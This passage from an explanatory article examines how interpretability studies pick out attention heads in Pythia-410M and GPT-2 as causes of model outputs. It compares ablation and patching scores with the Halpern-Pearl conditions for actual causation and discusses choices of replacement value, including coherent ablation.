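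The search first ranks all 384 heads by how much each contributes directly to the count effect. It keeps the top 192, tests them one at a time, and keeps the best 48. It then builds a set by repeatedly adding the head that most improves the average of shrink and match. It stops when shrink reaches 0.85 and match reaches 0.70, or when the set has 12 heads.

Different sets do well on the two scores. The sets Li and colleagues selected by ablation alone averaged 0.89 on shrink and 0.65 on match, while those selected by patching alone averaged 0.73 on shrink and 0.90 on match. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a similar difference in another model. Zeroing all heads outside one set preserved much of the model's accuracy, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the heads the study had selected as its circuit.

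### Results on letters and on sentences

The last column gives the shrink for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Order of letters | Count effect | Heads chosen | Shrink | Match | Random shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.24 | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.020 |
| Cs first | 1.97 | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.043 |
| Alternating | 1.66 | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.061 |
| Random | 3.18 | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.069 |

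Removing between 1 and 12 heads reduced the count effect by 65.5% to 91.6%. The search did not reach its threshold for shrink with the Cs first, even with all 12 heads.

Li and colleagues chose and evaluated the sets on separate batches of prompts. But three of the four orders were fixed, which allows only one prompt for each count, so for those orders the two batches contained the same prompts. Their tests on other counts are more informative. When they varied the number of Bs from 0 to 200, removing the same heads made the response to the count 65% to 90% less steep. On three new pairs of counts, shrink averaged between 0.61 and 0.84, depending on the order.

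They also tested whether heads chosen using letter prompts matter for prompts made of sentences. Each new prompt contained 16 reports about an item's state, such as open or closed. Half the reports were negative, such as "the item is not closed", and the two state words appeared equally often, so counting them did not give the answer. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether more reports supported one state than the other, and it was right 77.2% of the time. Removing eight heads chosen on letter prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answer words lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Removing eight heads chosen on the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points, and removing random heads lowered it by 0.8 points.

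Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads may help to produce the answer word rather than weigh the evidence. Results with other answer words give this explanation some support. The heads chosen with "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the count effect when Li and colleagues measured it with "yes" and "no", but only 38% with "cat" and "dog". A new search using "cat" and "dog" found heads that removed 64%.

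### Comparing the rule with AC1 to AC3

AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. It holds automatically because, on every run, each head produces some output and the model has some preference.

AC2 requires that changing the candidate cause changes the outcome. Suppose the model actually received the prompt with 150 Bs. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from the 50-B prompt is then a but-for test of the whole set of heads. Patching the 150-B outputs into the 50-B run tests only whether they are sufficient for the outcome in that run.

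Shrink is further from AC2 than its usual description as a test of necessity suggests, because the experimenter removes the heads on both prompts and compares the results. In the example where y was 3 and 1, suppose that removing the heads leaves y at 3 on the 150-B prompt and raises it from 1 to 3 on the other. Shrink is then 1 because the difference between the prompts has disappeared, even though the model's preference on the 150-B prompt did not depend on the heads. Li and colleagues warn that "necessity" and "sufficiency" refer only to their particular tests.

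The combined rule also selects sets that the definition would not. Let heads A and B both be 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and let the output be either A ∧ B or A ∨ B.

| Output | Heads tested | Shrink | Match, patching into first prompt | Match, patching into second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B | A alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A ∨ B | A alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either | A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

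A alone has an average match of 0.5 in both cases, which is below the threshold, so the search selects the pair. For A ∨ B, this agrees with the modified definition. For A ∧ B, each head alone is a cause of the first output, so the pair is too large. Because the rule requires a set that can both remove and recreate the effect, it can include heads that AC3 would exclude. In the experiments on Pythia-410M, the average scores for the two patching directions differed by less than 0.05 in every order, so each chosen set as a whole showed neither of these one-sided patterns.

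The preference for small sets approximates AC3, but the search only adds heads and never removes them. For the alternating letters, it did not test the second and third heads without the first. In a repeat of the study at higher numerical precision, between 17% and 31% of the tested additions lowered a set's score, so a smaller set can sometimes score higher.

The search also returns only one set, whereas an outcome can have many actual causes. For the random order, three runs chose sets of eight, seven and six heads, and the two least similar sets shared five of the nine heads they contained between them. Runs can differ like this without any of them having gone wrong. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. Within each model, the circuits contained different connections but seemed to perform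 the same computation.

The rule has no counterpart to a contingency because it doesn't hold any head outside the chosen set fixed. A backup head can therefore hide the effect of a head it replaces.

### An average effect of one half

Actual causation concerns a single case, but most scores for attention heads are averages over many prompts. *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, a page in a public framework for checking claims about network internals, gives the example of a head with an average patching score of 0.5 over 100 inputs. This average could mean that the head contributes moderately to every output, or that it is decisive on half the inputs and irrelevant on the rest.

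Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 0.8 on each of 100 inputs. If the head always contributes 0.5, removing it reduces the lead to 0.3 and never changes the answer, so the head is not a but-for cause of any answer. If it contributes 1 on 50 inputs and 0 on the rest, its average contribution is still 0.5, but removing it reduces the lead to −0.2 on those 50 inputs, so it is a but-for cause of 50 answers. A head that contributes 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half would average 0 and might not appear in the results.

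Something similar happened in Pythia-410M. With the Bs first, the search selected a single head in layer 10, which had a match of 0.974 in that order but only 0.129 when Li and colleagues tested it with the Cs first. The average, about 0.55, is far from both values. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite research on the task of choosing between two names, in which circuits traced for individual prompts fell into distinct families.

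In the three fixed orders, Li and colleagues' averages cover only one prompt for each count, so they describe single occasions. But the outcome is how much a preference changes, rather than which of the two words the model chooses. The accuracy test on the reports is closer to actual causation. If zero counts as a possible value for the eight heads, then wherever removing them turned a right answer into a wrong one, they were, or contained, an actual cause of the right answer. This must have happened on at least 8.2% of the questions, since accuracy fell by that much overall, but the average does not identify which ones.

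Measuring changes in probability instead of changes in the answer makes a test more sensitive, but it also changes the outcome being explained. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying questions right, typically giving the right word a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the five most important heads would lower that to about 29%, based on the average effect on log probability. The right word could still be the model's first choice at 29%, in which case the head was a cause of the model's confidence but not a but-for cause of its answer.

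The framework's page includes a plan for testing the Halpern-Pearl conditions on each input separately. As of May 2026, the page listed the program as "a stub awaiting implementation". The program would start with all the other components ablated and restore them gradually until the output depends on the candidate. Ablation gives those components values they did not actually have, which the 2005 version of the definition allows but the modified version does not. However, the page's summary leaves out the clause that stops the 2005 version from counting Billy's throw as a cause.

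### What to put in a head's place

Ablating a head must remove only that head's contribution. GPT-2 concatenates the outputs of a layer's heads and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, which removed a little of every head's contribution. The effects it measured had a correlation of only 0.057 with the effects of removing the heads correctly, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

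The experimenter must then choose a replacement value. Zero is the simplest, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is "an arbitrary value to the model" rather than a neutral one. Other options are the head's mean output, a value resampled from another input, and the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions.

The choice can decide whether a head counts as a cause. Suppose a head adds 4 to the right answer's lead on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half, and the rest of the network subtracts 3. The model answers correctly when the total is above 0. On the prompt being tested, the head adds 6.

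| Replacement | Head's contribution | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | right |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | wrong |
| Mean | 5 | 2 | right |
| Resampled from a prompt where it adds 4 | 4 | 1 | right |

The head counts as a but-for cause of the right answer under zeroing, but not under the other replacements. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into an average and a part that varies with the input. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. In this example, the right answer depends on the constant 5, not on the extra 1 the head adds on this prompt.

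The reverse can also happen. Suppose a head adds 1 on this prompt and −3 on another, and the rest of the network adds 0.5. Zeroing the head leaves a total of 0.5, and the answer stays right. Resampling the head's output from the other prompt gives a total of −2.5, and the answer becomes wrong.

The Halpern-Pearl definition does not determine which replacement is correct, because whoever builds the causal model has to specify each variable's possible values. The first head is a cause if it can be 0, but not if it can be only 4 or 6. Normality favours the second model, since the head never outputs 0 in ordinary use. But zero is the right value for asking what would happen if someone deleted the head from the network.

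A constant part of a head's output matters less for shrink, because shrink compares two prompts. Suppose the head adds 6 on one prompt and 4 on the other, giving totals of 3 and 1. Zeroing changes both totals to −3, and mean ablation changes both to 2. Shrink is 1 either way, although only zeroing changes the answers. Real networks do not simply add up their heads' outputs, so Li and colleagues tested eight combinations of ablation and patching methods on fixed sets of heads. The heads kept a substantial effect throughout, but in every order at least one combination put the set below the 0.85 threshold, with the lowest shrink ranging from 0.52 to 0.81 across orders.

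The choice of replacement value sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Removing a group of heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zero, the mean or values matched to each prompt.

### Changing the input instead

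Even a resampled value can put a network into a state that no input would produce, because the other components keep their original values. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) proposes "coherent" ablations, which avoid this by changing the input in small steps until a neuron goes silent, rather than overwriting the neuron's activation. The effects of the changed input spread through the unaltered network.

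Bleher tried this on small networks that classify points in a plane by quadrant. In one of them, when x and y are both positive, one neuron has the value x, another has the value y, and a third in the next layer adds them. At the point (2, 2), their activations are 2, 2 and 4. Ordinary ablation sets the third neuron to 0 and leaves the first two at 2, a combination that no input can produce. Coherent ablation moves the point to (0, 0), where all three activations are 0.

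The method therefore finds that silencing the third neuron affects the first two, although information flows only the other way. For each quadrant in this network, it found ten links between pairs of neurons. Four ran backwards like this, and two were between neurons in the same layer. The links correctly describe which activations change together, but under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition the third neuron is not a cause of the first two, because changing its activation cannot change theirs.

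Coherent ablation also limits which neurons an experimenter can change together. In another of Bleher's networks, two neurons' activations add up to 2 on some inputs, so the method cannot silence both and leaves those inputs unchanged. The method would be even harder to apply to a language model, because words do not change in small steps.

Coherent ablation keeps a network in states it can actually reach, which avoids the artificial damage that zeroing may cause but also rules out some contingencies used to identify actual causes. For example, the contingency that identifies Suzy's throw as a cause has Billy throwing at an intact bottle and missing. The equations of the story never produce that state on their own, so a coherent ablation could not create it.
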